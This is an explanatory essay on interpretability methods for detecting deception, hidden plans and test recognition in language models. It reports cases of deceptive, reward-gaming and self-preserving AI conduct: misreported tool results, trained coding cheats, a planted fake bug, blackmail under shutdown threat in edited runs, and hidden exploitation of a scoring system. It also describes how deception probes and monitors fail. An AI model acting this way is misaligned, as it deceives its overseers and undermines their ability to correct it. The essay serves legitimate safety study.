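Whether a map that fails under stress counts as usable depends on which rides we consider. On ordinary rides, the network uses its map at almost every turn, which makes the map deployable in Lepori and colleagues' sense. The map can also support behaviour that training did not reward. The network's routes normally wander like the random walks it learned from, and its successful rides are 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. Beckmann and colleagues reduced this ratio to 1.26 by changing the activations along a single direction, while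 the share of rides ending at the goal fell only from 95 to 89 percent. A collection of memorised walks would be unlikely to contain so many near-shortest routes.

However, a taxi could make most of these trips by heading towards its goal and avoiding turns that don't exist, without planning a route in advance. The analysis does not show that the network compares routes, and the network's vocabulary cannot express that a street is closed. No one has tested whether the map helps the network learn something new. One could test this with the 2025 method by training the network on a few examples of a different question, such as which of two landmarks is closer to the taxi. If it learned to answer much faster than the shortest-route networks did, its map would be useful for more than giving directions.

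## Which claims matter for alignment

Researchers could check the taxi network's map against the real streets of Manhattan. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often concerns concepts with no such reference, such as deception. Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model that is strongly present when the model misleads someone. They could make at least four claims about it, and each needs different evidence:

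| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature reliably signals deception in deployment | Detection and false-alarm rates on cases like those in real use |
| Editing the feature changes the model's conduct | Edits that change what the model does, compared with control edits |
| The model reasons from the feature | Edits whose effects depend, as they should, on the rest of the situation |
| The model has no hidden plan to deceive | A search of nearly every situation, layer and form in which a plan could exist |

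A signal can be reliable without an internal model, or even access to the model being monitored. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, tested probes on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed records of work done by Gemini. The probes detected falsified results quite well without access to Gemini's activations, so whatever they detected was in the records as GLM processed them.

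An edit can also change behavior without involving an internal model. For example, a direction that made every answer more cautious would probably make threats rarer. Reasoning about deception requires more, because the model has to connect deception with other things it represents, such as who is listening and what they already know. One clear example can show that a model has a hidden plan, but no number of harmless examples can rule one out.

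### A "deception" feature under four hypotheses

A feature labelled "deception" might mark text about deception, a character who deceives someone, or a false answer by the model itself. Or it might be part of a plan that relies on what the listener believes. For each kind of feature, the table gives one situation in which that feature should be active and the others should not.

| Situation | Topic | Character | False answer | Plan |
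|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads an encyclopedia entry on fraud law | yes | no | no | no |
| It reads a story in which Ana pockets the last biscuit and tells Ben there are none left | no | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a wrong quiz answer, and the model says that France's capital is Lyon | no | no | yes | no |
| The model is selling a car. It truthfully says that a mechanic inspected the brakes last month, but not that they failed | no | no | no | yes |

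Comparing the encyclopedia entry with the biscuit story separates the topic of deception from a character's deceptive behaviour, since nobody deceives anyone in the entry and the story doesn't mention lying. Comparing the story with the quiz separates a character's deception from the model's own false answer. Comparing the quiz with the car sale separates false answers from plans to deceive, because the quiz answer misleads nobody, while everything the model says about the brakes is true.

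Real features may not fit the table neatly. A feature might respond to deception by anyone, including the model, and so be active in both the biscuit story and the car sale. To test for a plan, researchers could change only what the customer knows. If the customer has already read the mechanic's report, leaving out the result can't mislead them, so a model that plans around the customer's beliefs should change its approach. The researchers could then return to the original prompt and edit only the model's representation of what the customer knows. If the model now mentions the failed inspection, its choice of words depended on that representation. They should also remove the deception feature before the model mentions the brakes. If the sentence stays the same, the feature may only describe what the model is doing.

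In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's activations into text and found references to deception only at the misreported answer, not before it. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and that answer outweighed the tool's result.

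A second case is harder to interpret. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. It was trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it began to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. It showed almost none in a version without this training. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common when the model had only seen the documents, so it may just have come to associate coding with texts about cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal, which fits intent better. A stronger test would be to remove these words from the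 activations and check whether the model cheats less.

### Standards for a belief

A model's false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie, so researchers who want to detect lies need a way to tell what the model represents as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation a belief.

*Accuracy* means that the representation usually matches the facts on subjects we expect the model to know. Researchers can check this only where they know the answers themselves. A probe that succeeds there may have found something that only correlates with truth, such as what most people say, and may fail on new subjects.

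*Coherence* means that the representation should be consistent across related statements. If it gives "the brakes work" a probability of 0.9, it should give "the brakes don't work" 0.1, and it shouldn't give "the brakes work and the tyres are new" more than 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be approximately coherent, so coherence alone doesn't show that a representation is the model's belief. For instance, the beliefs of a character in a well-written novel are coherent, but they aren't the model's.

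*Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, from car brakes to European capitals. This is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real language models to fall in the middle. A highly uniform representation would let researchers find out what a model believes about subjects where they can't check the answers. This would be especially valuable for detecting deception, because lies are most dangerous when nobody else knows the truth.

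*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it acts. Editing experiments test this standard. A representation could meet the other three standards without affecting the model's actions, like the unused copy of the tile in the ring world.

Some philosophers think a system can have beliefs without any particular internal representation of them, for instance by behaving in the right way. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that their standards, especially uniformity, depart from such accounts. They want something researchers could find and measure inside a model.

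### How well deception probes generalise

Deception probes are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.96 to 0.999 in 2025 on strategic deception that was not in the probes' training data. In a later study of four models, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced the average AUROC outside the probes' original subject area to 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261, although that training never rewarded the models for fooling a probe.

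*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a simpler explanation for a truth probe scoring below 0.5 than that the model has stopped representing the truth. Suppose researchers train the probe on a model that is following an instruction to answer correctly. For the capital of France, "Paris" is both the true answer and the one the instruction prescribes, so the probe could learn to detect either property. If a new instruction tells the model to answer "Lyon", the true answer is no longer the prescribed one. The two sets of labels are now exact opposites, so a probe that scores 0.08 at detecting true answers must score 0.92 at detecting prescribed ones. Its readings still depend on something related to truth, but the training examples didn't determine whether a high reading means that an answer is true or that it is prescribed.

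Retraining the probe for each new condition can add to the confusion. On one version of the prompt, a retrained probe scored 0.080, while an unchanged probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had scored perfectly on new examples in which the model followed an instruction to answer correctly. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by including cases where the true answer differs from the one the model was told to give, just as the biscuit story and the car sale separate different kinds of deception.

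*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best one for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. But on artificial data, probes chosen in advance for a known kind of deception also often beat the baseline. If these models had a uniform representation of deception, we would expect one good probe to work almost as well as many specialised ones.

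A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsified results, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. A detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9 percent at the 2 percent rate.

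Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 20 neutral turns and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless runs will trigger at least one. A probe with this error rate could help reviewers decide which runs to read first, but it would be a poor basis for stopping agents automatically or for concluding that the unflagged runs were honest.

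### Edits that change what a model does

Researchers can read many features that have little effect when edited. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. What matters for alignment is how the model behaves in a realistic task, which is harder to test than whether an edit makes it name a different capital.

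Gurnee and colleagues ran one such test. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an honest, principled reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 test cases, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and the model had to write a progress report. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, on a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (presenting the fake as real).

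The researchers then removed the Jacobian-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, which the training had made more active. This raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so general damage to the model's honesty can't explain the increase. The result was less clear in 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden directive to deceive the user. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the edit raised it to 0.23, but the edit also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48.

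Another experiment tested whether a model acts on its recognition that it is being tested. In the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day, and reads emails revealing the executive's affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the plan. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

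The unedited model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt. This could have been because it objected to blackmail or because it recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark" from the middle layers at every token:

| | Unedited | Test-related words removed |
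|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The drop from 71 to 3 percent partly follows from how the lens is defined. The change in behavior is more informative, because nobody added a direction for blackmail and an increase from 0 to 13 is unlikely to be chance. In some edited runs, the model treated the shutdown as real and decided that blackmail was its only option.

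In the great majority of edited runs, however, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour but not the only one. The experiment compared the edited runs only with unedited ones, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from removing these particular concepts. The removed words included "fake", "sham" and "fals", which could matter for reasoning about honesty as well as for recognising tests. Removing 28 unrelated words with an equally strong edit would be a useful control.

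If the model reasons from its belief that it is being tested, the effect of that belief should also depend on what the test seems to reward. Researchers could run the scenario once with background information suggesting that the testers want the model to refuse, and once with information suggesting that they want it to carry out the blackmail. A model that reasons about the test should be more inclined to refuse in the first case than in the second, and removing the test-related directions should shrink that difference. If those directions simply made the model more cautious, removing them should increase blackmail in both cases.

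### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into short texts. In each autoencoder, one language model receives an activation in place of a word and writes an explanation of it, and a second rebuilds the activation from the explanation alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The explanations preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

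Unlike the Jacobian lens, this method can express ideas that take more than a word. But the training doesn't reward true explanations, and some are false. For example, an explanation for a text on Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

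To look for unspoken recognition of a test, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had a language model judge the explanation for each token. If any explanation indicated that Claude was aware of a test, they counted the whole response as showing awareness. On 186 explanations, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 97 percent of the time.

They applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. In real coding sessions, used for comparison, it flagged 2 of 50 responses, both from conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, the model never said it was being tested. The model said so more than 5 percent of the time only in the blackmail scenario.

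A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations mentions a test, so small error rates matter. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, about 5 percent of responses would be flagged by mistake. The comparison with real sessions guards against this, but 50 sessions give only a rough estimate of the error rate.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises that it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure responded to changes that should affect this recognition. Steering the model towards or away from recognising a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use. For example, they turned a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure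 fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with the Jacobian lens, using a score based only on the words "fictional" and "simulation". Steering again moved the score as expected on all six evaluations, and the realistic prompts lowered it on all 11, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. The score also separated the individual positions that the autoencoder had flagged from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the autoencoder, although neither method provides ground truth.

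It is less certain what the model recognised. The examples that counted as aware include "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a programming benchmark. A model could recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested, and without behaving differently. The method also missed some awareness in the blackmail scenario, where it found awareness less often than the model stated it, even at tokens next to the statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

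In one case, the researchers also tested whether Claude acted on something it had recognised but not mentioned. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the explanation of an activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Claude's activation at that token made it choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it probably affected Claude's choice by changing how it interpreted the formula. This is better evidence of reasoning than a readable feature, but it comes from a toy example, and the researchers found that the original behaviour was sensitive to the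 exact prompt.

### Showing that a plan is absent

The same methods can find hidden goals that researchers have planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its training's scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured chocolate. An AI agent with access to the autoencoder could often discover the reason for this behaviour without seeing the model's training data. Agents with earlier tools had not done this reliably.

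But the result depended on which layer the researchers examined. The output of an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network included the scoring system, while the output of one trained two thirds of the way through included individual habits but not the reason behind them. Someone who had used only the later layer could have concluded that the habits were unrelated.

To rule out a hidden plan, researchers would have to show that their tools have no gaps where one could go undetected. The autoencoder's explanations leave out 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and the Jacobian lens may miss concepts that have no one-word name. A well-practised behaviour might also run automatically, as line breaking did in the earlier experiments, without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore decline to claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, or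 that every sophisticated plan would have to show up in it.

Covering enough situations is just as difficult. If researchers test a model in 3,000 independent situations and never see a behaviour, they can be about 95 percent confident that it occurs in less than one in a thousand situations of that kind. That is weak evidence against a plan the model would carry out in one situation in a million, and even weaker evidence against one it would carry out only when sure that nobody is testing it.

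Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence to judge this risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misalignment, a review of how the models were trained, and direct assessments of their behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, good behaviour in those assessments would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Detecting unspoken recognition helps to estimate how much weaker, but it can't show that a model has no hidden plan.

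### What interpretability is for

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim to explain how networks work or to produce tools that are useful now. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down into parts and explaining how those parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems.

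Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and judges its progress by measurable results.

An episode from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 supports this approach. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations from the autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the user being a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. The researchers found the cause without explaining the mechanism, and they did so with a tool whose explanations sometimes contain fabricated claims.

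The case for understanding mechanisms is that it could help prevent failures nobody has seen yet. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's structure. Researchers would track that structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail on a given range of inputs, and train the model to reduce that estimate. They wouldn't need an example of the failure to do this. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an early aim of the field was to anticipate problems in models that didn't exist yet.

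The poor results for deception probes after further training show that a detector can stop working even when nobody is trying to defeat it. But they don't show that researchers need a full account of the mechanism, because researchers could retest a detector after each round of training, and choosing better examples can resolve some of the ambiguity about what it detects. Lindsey doesn't claim that detectors are enough, and Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

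In practice, it matters whether researchers can get real examples of the failure they are worried about. They can collect new cases of falsified results after every training run and recalibrate a detector without knowing how it works. For a catastrophic plan that no model has yet carried out, they have only artificial examples, and a detector that works on those may not detect a real one. Winer's approach is meant for this case, but it would need general estimation methods that the Alignment Research Center has yet to develop.
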